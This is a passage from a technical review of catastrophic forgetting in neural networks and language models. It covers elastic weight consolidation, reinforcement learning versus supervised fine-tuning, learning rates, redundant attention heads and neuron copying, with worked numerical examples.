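θ*_A,ᵢ is the value of weight i after training on task A, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix, and it measures how much a small change in that weight changes the network's output probabilities. Near a minimum, Fᵢ matches the second derivative of the old loss, so the penalty approximates the curvature term.

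In the two-weight example, task A depends only on θ₁, so F is 1 for θ₁ and 0 for θ₂. The penalty holds θ₁ in place and leaves θ₂ free, so training can reach (1, −2). With λ = 1, a penalty that treats both weights alike would stop training at (⅓, −⅔), with a loss of 0.22 on each task.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same difference in a network that learned to recognize handwritten digits. For each new task, they shuffled the pixels of every image in a new fixed order. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A uniform penalty protected those tasks better but kept the network from learning the new ones properly. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned the new tasks well and still performed well on the old ones. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the study in a paper with the same title and confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting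 on such tasks but slightly impairs new learning.

The researchers then trained agents on ten Atari games in turn. They capped the score on each game at 1, roughly human level, so the maximum total was 10. Agents trained without the penalty never got a total above 1, because they forgot each game as they learned the next. Agents with the penalty learned several games but did not match ten separate networks. The penalty alone doesn't explain their success, because these agents also had other help, including a module that recognized the current game, a few weights specific to each game and a network about four times the usual size.

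The formula's main weakness is that it treats each weight separately. Suppose the two-weight network learns the tasks in reverse order. After learning B, it is at (0, −1), and A requires θ₁ = 1. Raising θ₁ by 1 and lowering θ₂ by 1 would leave B's sum unchanged. But B depends on both weights, so F is 1 for each and the formula penalizes both changes. At λ = 1, training stops at (½, −1) with a loss of 0.125 on each task, although (1, −2) solves both.

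Kirkpatrick and colleagues also found that F doesn't always identify the weights that matter. They trained an agent on one game and then added random noise to its weights. Noise limited to changes that should have had no effect, based on F, was as harmful as noise that was only made smaller for the weights with high F. The method also needs data from the old task to calculate F, and developers who fine-tune a language model often can't get its pretraining data.

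### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Researchers increasingly study how much training changes a language model's answers, as well as its weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a fixed set of answers written by people or by another model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training data is on-policy if the current version of the model produced it.

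In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion weights. They trained it separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on six benchmarks of other abilities, such as common-sense reasoning and programming. They also trained a robot-control model, OpenVLA 7B, to pick up a can, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Because each method's settings affect how much a model learns and forgets, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting.

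Performance on the old tasks hardly changed as the models improved on the new one through reinforcement learning, but it fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics. In supervised runs on the chemistry questions, Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights all had much the same trade-off between performance on the new task and on the old ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

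KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)]

Suppose a question has two correct answers, one plain and one formal. The original model gives the plain answer with probability 0.3, the formal one with probability 0.1 and a wrong one with probability 0.6. Reinforcement learning that rewards both correct answers equally would ideally keep their ratio and end at 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Supervised training on formal answers alone would end at 0, 1 and 0. Both trained models always answer correctly, but the first diverges from the original by log(1/0.4) = 0.92 and the second by log(1/0.1) = 2.30.

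The researchers tested this explanation on a small image network that had learned to classify both digits and clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the weights, scaled by Fisher information as in elastic weight consolidation, accounted for only 58 per cent. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent.

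Supervised training can also cause little forgetting if the answers it uses are close to the original model's. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels that would change the network's outputs least. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting than standard supervised training when the researchers removed the penalty for wrong answers. This suggests that the advantage came from training on the model's own answers, called on-policy data.

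In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion weights. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. Developers often add a retention signal to reinforcement learning, in the form of a penalty for moving away from the original model. Removing this penalty made little difference, except in Llama models trained on instruction following.

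One of their results is harder to reconcile with Shenfeld and colleagues' account. Supervised training on the original model's own correct answers still caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning for a similar gain. Yet Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions containing only correct answers, the distribution of these answers diverges least from the original model. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed sample makes those answers too likely instead of preserving the whole distribution. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially, which supports this explanation.

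Chen and colleagues also found a case in which reinforcement learning forgets more than supervised training. They simulated old and new behaviour as two bell curves. When the model had only one curve of its own, it had to move that curve to learn the new behaviour. For the same gain in the new behaviour, its overlap with the old behaviour fell by 0.70 with reinforcement learning and by 0.64 with supervised training. When the model had a second curve, reinforcement learning moved that one and left the old curve largely intact, while supervised training reduced the overlap by 0.12. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore depended on a separate component that could change, as in gene duplication.

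*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a similar model with two components. Supervised training without old data ends with no probability on the old component, whereas the reinforcement learning objective barely disturbs the old component if the two are far apart. But the target in this version of reinforcement learning explicitly includes the old behaviour, so the model is trained to retain it from the start.

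Supervised training can cause forgetting even if every example is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows this in a linear classifier trained on tasks that share the same rule for which answers are correct. The examples also favour some correct answers over others. When the classifier fits these arbitrary preferences, it shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers, which the old tasks depend on. This forgetting is avoidable because the rule doesn't change between tasks.

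### Changes inside the network

A model's outputs don't fully show what has changed inside it. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and looked for the attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) involved in answering them. They replaced heads' normal activity with activity from altered questions and searched for a small set of heads for which this changed the answer.

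Rojas Nunez and colleagues found 297 such heads in the original model. The model still used about 68 per cent of them after reinforcement learning, compared with 52 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. The model trained with reinforcement learning also kept more of its old abilities, although its outputs had a larger KL divergence from the original model's. They conclude that output divergence may not reliably predict forgetting.

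This doesn't directly refute Shenfeld and colleagues, because they measured divergence on the new task, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues describe measuring it on the old ones. The difference in heads is also less clear than it looks, because the 297 heads were about half of those in the model, and two unrelated sets of that size would overlap by about half. The 52 per cent after supervised training is only slightly above the 46 per cent expected by chance, while the 68 per cent is well above its chance level of 51.

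The reinforcement learning run also started from the supervised fine-tuned model. Some of its advantage must therefore come from recovering heads, or from variation in the search, rather than from preserving heads throughout. The study covers only one model and one kind of component. It is a reason to look beyond output divergence, but not yet good evidence for a different law.

### The learning rate

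Models fine-tuned at higher learning rates forget more, even when they have learned the new data equally well. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four language models (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3), each with a billion weights, on conversations and compared checkpoints that had reached the same training loss. Models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had moved further from those of the original model.

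Part of the explanation is that doubling the step size roughly doubles this movement but less than doubles the reduction in loss. Large steps therefore move the representations further for the same amount of learning. In the two-weight example, the step size wouldn't change the end point, because the weights always move by equal amounts. But when Rofin and colleagues trained a simple two-layer network, large steps erased pretrained features that the new task didn't need, while small steps preserved more of them.

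Pretraining also affects how much a model later forgets. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle where the loss curves more steeply. As the expansion predicts, the same change in the weights raises the loss more where curvature is high. Rofin and colleagues connect this steeper curvature to earlier findings that longer pretraining can produce a better base model but a worse fine-tuned one.

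However, keeping the learning rate low throughout fine-tuning can limit how well a model learns the new task. Chen and colleagues found that cutting the rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001 in supervised training reduced forgetting but left the model worse at the new task, even after ten passes through the data instead of two.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, tried to avoid this cost by varying the rate. They proved that, for small steps, the rise in the old loss in one step is at most roughly proportional to

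η√L

where L is the new task's loss on the current batch of examples. They therefore made the rate inversely proportional to √L, so that a batch with a loss of 4 gets half the rate of a batch with a loss of 1. Their schedule, called FINCH, uses a running average of the loss and caps the rate.

In one test, models learned facts about 200 fictional authors. The table gives the models' accuracy on questions about the authors and their average change in score, in percentage points, on four benchmarks of older abilities.

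| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: old abilities | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| Uniform penalty on weight changes | 83.5% | −5.4 | 82.8% | −6.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

Across these tests and others on chemistry and the Galician language, FINCH reduced forgetting by an average of 93 per cent. The proof gives only an upper limit on the damage, and the actual damage may be much smaller, so the case for the schedule depends on the experiments. They suggest that most of the forgetting in these tasks was avoidable, since the models learned just as much when they forgot less.

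### Output embeddings of unused tokens

In October 2026, Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the forgetting in some language models to one set of weights. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. For each token t it has a list of weights called an output embedding, w_t. The model multiplies this by h, its internal representation of the text so far, to get a score, and converts the scores into probabilities p_t that add up to 1. The gradient for w_t is

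(p_t − 1)h if t is the correct next token, and p_t h if it isn't

A token that never occurs in the new data is never the correct next token, so every training step changes its embedding to make it less probable. Training on Korean text does this to many tokens that the model needs for English or computer code.

These gradients are tiny, but Adam, a widely used training algorithm, enlarges their effect. It divides the recent average gradient m of each weight by the gradient's typical size √v plus a small constant ε:

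step = −η m/(√v + ε)

If the gradient always has the same sign, m and √v are about equal in size, so the weight moves at nearly the full learning rate even when the gradient is small. With a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ and the default ε of 10⁻⁸, the step is 91 per cent of the learning rate. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ reduces it to 0.1 per cent.

Han and colleagues trained models on 40 million tokens of Korean text and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English and code. In five models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion weights, freezing the output embeddings with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31 to 51 per cent without reducing what the models learned. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network, between the input and output embeddings, reduced it by 0.4 to 12 per cent.

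Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone removed 39 to 68 per cent of the forgetting in seven models of up to 12 billion weights, generally without reducing what they learned. But in six runs of the 410-million-weight Pythia model, forgetting, measured slightly differently, fell by only 5 to 47 per cent, and the runs with the smallest reductions also learned less Korean. An eighth model, Pythia-160M, collapsed at its usual learning rate and benefited only at lower ones. The change must be made during training, because editing the embeddings afterwards recovered less than 5 per cent of the loss.

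The forgetting that this change removes is avoidable, since the models could learn Korean about as well without that forgetting. It also differs from the decay of an unused gene, which is random, because training moves an unused embedding in a consistent direction at every step.

How much a model forgets depends strongly on which tokens are rare in the new data. Han and colleagues calculated the share of old text made up of these tokens. For the Pythia model with 410 million weights, the share was 34 per cent when the new data was mathematics, and the loss on old text rose by 0.04. The figures were 56 per cent and 0.08 for code, and 63 per cent and 0.66 for Korean. This share ranks datasets by how much one model forgets, but it doesn't predict how much different models will forget.

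Output embeddings contribute much less to forgetting when the new data uses familiar vocabulary. When Han and colleagues trained two Pythia models on instructions in English, freezing all the output embeddings removed less than 3 per cent of the forgetting. Freezing the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, removed 28 and 40 per cent in the two models but reduced learning by about 6 and 4 per cent. Raising ε for the body of the network also reduced forgetting in both models, but in one of them it reduced learning by more than normal variation between runs could explain. Han and colleagues attribute this reduction in learning to weights in the body that hold both old abilities and new knowledge.

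## Spare capacity and redundant circuits

After a gene is duplicated, one copy can change while the other keeps performing the original function. Developers don't normally copy parts of a network before fine-tuning it, but a large network might already contain something equivalent. Its weights might have room to store more, or some of its components might be able to take over the work of others. These are separate properties, and the evidence so far suggests that larger models have more spare capacity but that their components are less able to take over for one another.

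### Capacity in bits per weight

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training language models on random text. Such text has no patterns, so a model can predict it only by storing it. The researchers drew each token from a vocabulary of 2,048, which means that a token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information and a sequence of 64 tokens carries 704. If a model trained on N sequences gives sequence i the probability pᵢ, it has stored

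704N + Σ log₂ pᵢ

bits. A model that has learned nothing gives every sequence the probability 2⁻⁷⁰⁴, and the total is zero. A model that predicts every sequence with certainty has stored all 704N bits.

In models with 100,000 to 20 million weights, the total information stored rose as the researchers enlarged the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights stored about 25 million bits, the content of roughly 36,000 sequences. Using 32 bits of memory per weight instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that store the most.

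Other measurements differ. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per weight from invented facts, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the overall range as 2 to 4. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits for small transformers, in an experiment modelled on that of Morris and colleagues. Capacity therefore depends on more than the number of weights.

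These figures also don't measure how much of a model's capacity is in use. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. The model can't have stored most of that text, so subtracting the size of the text from the model's capacity doesn't give its spare capacity. The researchers found that models trained on real text memorize individual passages until their capacity is full, then memorize less and rely more on general patterns, which apply to many passages.

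### Replay with and without room to spare

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how spare capacity affects forgetting. They used replay to help the model retain what it had learned. The most effective form of replay penalized the KL divergence, averaged over replayed text, between the next-token probabilities of the original model and those of the model in training.

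A simpler penalty trains the model to predict the replayed tokens. On text that the original model wrote, both penalties push the weights in the same direction on average, but the KL penalty is less noisy. If the original model gave two possible next words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a sampled text contains only one of them, while the KL penalty uses both probabilities.

A frozen copy of the original model can generate the replayed text without a prompt, so this method doesn't need the old data that elastic weight consolidation requires. When Marek and colleagues gave the chat model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the start-of-text marker, it wrote passages that resembled pretraining data, including the beginning of a medical article and some Python code.

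In the simplest experiment, a model with 2 million weights learned to add three-digit numbers, reverse digits, sort them and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. With plain training, it lost the earlier tasks completely, but with self-generated replay it kept them all. The researchers also fine-tuned a model with 205 million weights on mathematics. Of the methods they compared, the model forgot least with the KL penalty, and self-generated text worked as well as real pretraining data.

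They then trained the Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge, whether the replayed text came from Llama or from another model's pretraining data. But training Llama to predict the other model's data caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this forced Llama to learn another body of text, while the KL penalty only required it to keep its predictions unchanged.

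Replay worked less well when the model had little spare capacity. None of the mixtures of English and Spanish tested gave models with 6 million weights a low loss on both languages, even when the models trained until they stopped improving, so the two tasks truly conflicted.

They then fine-tuned two such models on Spanish, with a KL penalty on self-generated text. One had been pretrained on 20 tokens per weight (about 120 million in all), a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. The other had been pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight (100 billion in all). The first model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The second could not improve in Spanish without getting worse in English, and changing the strength of the penalty only shifted the balance between the two languages.

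The first model also started out worse, so it may have had easy improvements left to make in both languages. A further experiment controlled for this by comparing models of different sizes that had reached the same pretraining loss, and the larger ones still forgot less. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target loss in Spanish within 100 passes through the data. Every model reached it when the penalty was weak, but forgot a great deal of English.

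In similar experiments with mathematics, replay reduced forgetting much more than increasing model size did. Spare capacity therefore does only part of what a second gene copy does. It provides room for a new function, but plain training may still overwrite the old one.

Most of these models had 46 million weights or fewer, and only the Llama model had more than a billion. Marek and colleagues inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss rather than measuring the stored information.

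### Overtraining and model size

Developers often train well beyond 20 tokens per weight, because a small model with a long pretraining is cheaper to run than a large one. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of longer pretraining using published checkpoints of OLMo-1B, which has about a billion weights. The base model kept improving between 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on instructions, the 3-trillion-token version was up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2 per cent worse on standard benchmarks. It did no better than a version pretrained on half as much text.

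A shortage of capacity can explain at most part of this. Springer and colleagues added random noise to the weights of small models pretrained for different lengths of time, and the same amount of noise did more damage to the models pretrained for longer. Noise gives a model nothing new to store, so lack of room can't explain the damage. Longer training seems to make the existing weights more fragile, which fits the steeper curvature that Rofin and colleagues found late in pretraining.

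Springer and colleagues explain the growing fragility with a linear network that has two layers, each a d × d table of weights. It learns the features of its data in order of strength. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ² but gives noise something new to disrupt. If the noise in each weight has variance γ², learning the feature changes the loss of the noisy network by about

2dγ²σ − σ²

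If 2dγ² is 0.2, a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 0.8, while one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.01. Strong features are learned first, so further training initially lowers the loss and later raises it.

Models with 7 billion weights did not show the effect after pretraining on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the effect may still appear in larger models after longer training.

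Other evidence on model size is mixed. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, larger models forgot less even without replay. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised training on Qwen models, size made little difference to how much they forgot. Marek and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss, whereas the larger Qwen models probably started out better and so had more to lose.

These comparisons don't separate the effect of width (the number of units in each layer) from that of depth (the number of layers). A wider network should have more directions in which its weights can change with little effect on the old task's loss, but Peng and colleagues' results suggest that training tends to follow directions in which that loss changes sharply.

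### Backup heads and self-repair

To look for redundancy, researchers remove a component, usually by setting its output to zero or substituting the output it produces on unrelated text. The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Anna and Paul went to the market, Paul gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Anna". Its margin is its score for "Anna" minus its score for "Paul".

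In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified a circuit for this task in which three heads, called name movers, do most of the final copying of the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers an average margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. Eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues called backup name movers, make up for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

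McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole layers when a model recalls facts. When they removed one attention layer, another took over part of its work. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so would favor backups. Without dropout, every component is always present in training, so a backup has no obvious benefit. Natural selection likewise doesn't preserve a redundant gene for later use.

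This compensation, called self-repair, also occurs on ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads in models from several families. If, for example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has restored 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and it sometimes restored more than the head had contributed.

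Possibly 30 per cent of the compensation for a removed component came from rescaling rather than from backup components. These models add up the outputs of their components and rescale the sum before the final step. Removing a component tends to make the sum smaller, so the rescaling amplifies the remaining outputs.

### Dormant parts and counterweights

A perfect backup would do nothing until the main component failed. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring single components in an intact model can't always distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore measured how much the effect of removing each head increased after they had removed the three name movers. This method ranked a backup above a non-backup head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model.

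Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the compensation depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision model.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are already active. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. Instead of simply removing this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information) to −1 (the opposite verdict). Within this range, the contribution of a later component usually followed a straight line:

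E(λ) = a + γλ

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, which means the component counteracts the main signal. Suppose a is 1 and γ is −3. The component lowers the correct verdict's margin by 2 in the intact model and raises it by 1 when the signal is missing. Its response to the signal is the same in both cases, even though it seems to have switched on. The output of a backup that activates only after a failure would instead stay constant until the signal became weak enough. When Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at three signal strengths and tested them at two others, the typical error was 9 per cent of the component's range.

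This account can include heads that look dormant. If a is 2 and γ is −2, the component's two terms cancel, so it contributes nothing in the intact model even though it always responds to the main signal. In the GPT-2 name task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test behaved as counterweights. But they had chosen the 81 components in the other models for their links to words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights elsewhere could be quite different.

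Earlier work on GPT-2 had found two kinds of compensation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair in the name task to two heads that normally lower the score of the name the model is about to give, and lower it less when the name movers are removed. The backup heads raise the name's score. The name movers' output normally reduces the backup heads' attention to the name, so they attend to it more when that output is gone.

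### Weaker repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared self-repair on the name task in six Pythia models. From each, they removed enough heads to take away 0.5 of the margin directly. In the smallest model, with 410 million weights, the rest of the network restored about 0.55, so the final margin was slightly higher than before the removal. In the largest, with 12 billion, 0.38 of the loss remained. A second family of models showed the same trend.

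The main reason is that suppressing heads have less effect in the larger models. They normally reduce the margin by 1.1 in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so there is less suppression to remove when the main heads fail. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the small models' early layers favour the right name too strongly and that later heads correct the excess. The larger models seem to need less correction. If so, self-repair is a side effect of how small models work, which would also explain why it appears without dropout.

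These findings all concern one task. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched four models for a backup to a different circuit, which handles the concept of animacy. It found no strong compact backup after the main circuit was removed, but notes that the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

### Unused, overlapping and copied parts

The table separates three situations that people can easily confuse. The last row assumes that either copy is enough on its own.

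| | Removing one part | Removing both parts | Room for a new function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused capacity | No damage | No damage | Yes |
| Overlapping parts, both in use | Damage varies, since one may compensate | Damage | Only at some cost to old functions |
| Exact copies | No damage | Complete loss of the function | Yes, if the other copy stays unchanged |

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) examines overlapping features in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. Removing two features from the same biological pathway had 74 per cent of the summed effect of removing each alone, and for three features the figure was 59 per cent. The paper treats these features as redundant copies, but removing one true spare copy would do nothing, and removing all of them would do far more damage than the sum of the separate effects.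 The result is better evidence that the features affect the same things while each still matters. The yeast proteins Msn2 and Msn4 overlap in a similar way.

The backup heads in GPT-2 come closer to spare copies, because removing all the heads together does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one separately, but they don't work in quite the same way as the main heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes circuits within one model that can replace one another but differ in structure, so they aren't copies.

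Training can produce real redundancy if it rewards a network for working when some of its parts fail. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) tests its methods on a small model trained to have redundant mechanisms. Each training step dropped each attention layer's contribution with a probability of 0.4, always keeping at least one.

### Superposition

A component may look unused because a test doesn't exercise it. This is especially likely in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is something the network detects, such as a French word or a date, and a dimension is one of the numbers in its internal representation. Two dimensions have room for only two features at right angles, but a network can fit in three if they interfere slightly.

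For example, it could represent three features by these pairs of numbers:

A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2), C = (−½, −√3/2)

The network reads out a feature by taking the dot product of the feature's pair of numbers with the current representation and setting negative results to zero. If only A is present, the result is 1 for A and −½ for B and C. The negative results become zero, so the reading is correct, as it is when only B or only C is present. If A and B occur together, each reads as ½ instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

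Suppose a developer tests this network only on data that contains A. The second number is always zero in these tests, so it seems free for a new task, even though it is the only number that differs between B and C. If retraining reversed its sign, the network would mistake B for C and C for B but still recognize A perfectly.

Superposition also makes spare capacity hard to locate. A network could add a fourth feature to the same two numbers, but this would increase interference with the other three. Its spare capacity might therefore be spread over weights that are already in use.

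### Retraining a redundant component

A network that can work without a component may still perform worse when training changes that component, because retraining can replace its output with a different one rather than just remove it. Suppose a component contributes 2 to a margin and the rest of the network makes up 1.5 when it is missing, so the margin falls by 0.5. If retraining changes the component's contribution to −2, the direct loss is 4. Even if the compensation doubles with the loss, to 3, as Ahmad and colleagues' straight lines would predict, the margin falls by 1. In their experiments, reversing the signal of one or two neurons reduced the models' overall margin by 53 to 57 per cent, even after compensation.

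Self-repair also compensates for some changes short of removal. Gupta and colleagues crudely rounded the weights of ten heads in the smallest Pythia model. This reduced direct contributions by 1.70 but lowered the margin by only 0.54. However, rounding mostly weakened the old signal. If retraining makes a component send a new signal that disrupts another task, a backup for the old function will not necessarily cancel that signal.

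Training can also change a component and its backup at the same time. Mutations occur independently in two gene copies, but a single gradient step can change both heads to reduce the loss on the new task.

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on sentences that ended with a random name not mentioned earlier. After three passes through the data, the main heads no longer copied the right name. In one example, the model gave the right name, Mary, a score of 21.70 and the unrelated name Elizabeth 21.40. The backup heads, which compensate well when the main heads are removed, had not preserved the behaviour. This was a harsh test because the new data trained the model to abandon the old behaviour. A task unrelated to names might have left the backups intact. A few passes through correct sentences restored the original mechanism.

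Chhabra and colleagues also fine-tuned the original model on correct sentences. One backup head then became a main name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The head was easy to recruit, but it was recruited for a function it could already perform. To find out whether it was free to take on a different function, researchers would have to retrain that head alone on a new task and then test the model on its old tasks, including those in which the head had seemed idle.

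## Copying neurons and layers so that the copies can diverge

A developer can copy part of a trained network exactly, which is much closer to gene duplication than GPT-2's backup heads are. The copy works immediately, but ordinary training may never make it differ from the original.

### Copying a neuron without changing the output

A neuron has incoming weights, which determine its activation, and outgoing weights, which determine how strongly that activation affects the next layer. To copy a neuron, a developer gives the copy the same incoming and outgoing weights, then halves the outgoing weights of both. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) introduced this method for widening a trained network.

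Suppose a neuron has incoming weights of 2 and −1 and an outgoing weight of 6. For inputs of 3 and 1, its activation is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and it adds 30 to the next layer. Two copies with the same incoming weights but outgoing weights of 3 add 15 each, so the total is still 30. The total stays the same for every input because each copy always has the same activation as the original. Halving the outgoing weights thus prevents the equivalent of the dosage effect that a second gene copy often has.

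To save training time, Chen and colleagues trained a narrow image classifier, with about 30 per cent of the usual number of weights in most layers, and then widened it to the standard size by copying neurons. The widened network learned faster than one with randomly initialized extra neurons, and it reached the same final accuracy as a standard network trained from scratch. But the narrow and widened networks learned the same task, so the experiment doesn't show whether a copy can protect an old task from a new one.

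### Why exact copies stay identical

Let w₁ and w₂ be the incoming weights of two copies, v₁ and v₂ their outgoing weights, and σ(w, x) the activation for input x. Together they contribute

v₁σ(w₁, x) + v₂σ(w₂, x)

to the next layer. Let e(x) be the rate at which the loss rises with this sum, and let E stand for the average over the training data. The gradients for copy i are

E[e(x) vᵢ ∇σ(wᵢ, x)] for its incoming weights, and E[e(x) σ(wᵢ, x)] for its outgoing weight.

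Immediately after copying, w₁ = w₂ and v₁ = v₂, so both copies have the same gradients. A training step therefore changes them by the same amount and leaves them equal. The same is true of every later step, so the copies never diverge.

The pair can then do only what a single neuron could do, but it learns at a different speed. Halving the outgoing weights halves the gradients of the incoming weights, and the combined outgoing weight changes twice as fast as before.

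*SPARKLING* (2026) calls this a symmetry lock and shows that more elaborate training algorithms don't break it. AdamW, a variant of Adam, keeps running averages of the gradients, and the lock holds if these averages also start equal for both copies. Muon transforms each update to make its directions more independent, but two identical blocks of weights still receive identical updates.

Adding a small amount of random noise to one copy makes the two copies differ, but it also slightly changes the network's output. Chen and colleagues recommend adding noise unless training already treats the copies differently at random, as dropout does. Unequal outgoing weights can also make the copies diverge. If one copy gets 70 per cent of the original outgoing weight and the other gets 30 per cent, the output is unchanged, but the gradient for the first copy's incoming weights is 7/3 as large as the gradient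 for the second's. Unequal weights don't help if the original neuron is already at a minimum, because the average gradient there is zero for both copies.

A gate can make the copies diverge by sending them different inputs to learn from. But the gate can't learn which copy to choose while both give the same output, because its choice doesn't affect the loss. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) makes this point about a model with two linear components, and notes that small random differences in their weights or gradients are enough to start the separation. Without such differences, the gate has to choose based on something else, such as a task label.

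Copied neurons both keep working but may do the same work indefinitely, whereas mutations soon make duplicated genes differ, usually by disabling one copy (Ohno's dilemma). Adding noise to the copied neurons is like adding a few mutations at the start. Gradient descent then determines whether the difference grows or shrinks.

### A copy that frees a stuck neuron

A small example shows how a copy can help even when it starts with nothing new. Suppose a unit's output is a bump of height 1 centred on θ:

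σ(θ, x) = exp(−(x − θ)²/2)

Training can move the bump but can't change its height or width. The unit should output 0.25 at both x = 2 and x = −2, and the loss is the mean squared error over these two points.

At θ = 0, the output is 0.135 at both points, and the loss is (0.135 − 0.25)² = 0.0131. Moving the bump right to θ = 0.1 brings it closer to one point but further from the other, which changes the outputs to 0.164 and 0.110 and raises the loss to 0.0134. The unit is at a stable minimum, and no other position gives a lower loss.

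Two copies can replace the unit, each contributing half of the output. With both at θ = 0, the output is unchanged. If one moves to 0.1 and the other to −0.1, the output at each point is the average of 0.164 and 0.110, or 0.137, and the loss falls to 0.0127. With the copies at about 0.79 and −0.79, the nearer copy has an activation of 0.48 at each point and the other has 0.02. Their average is 0.25, so the loss is zero.

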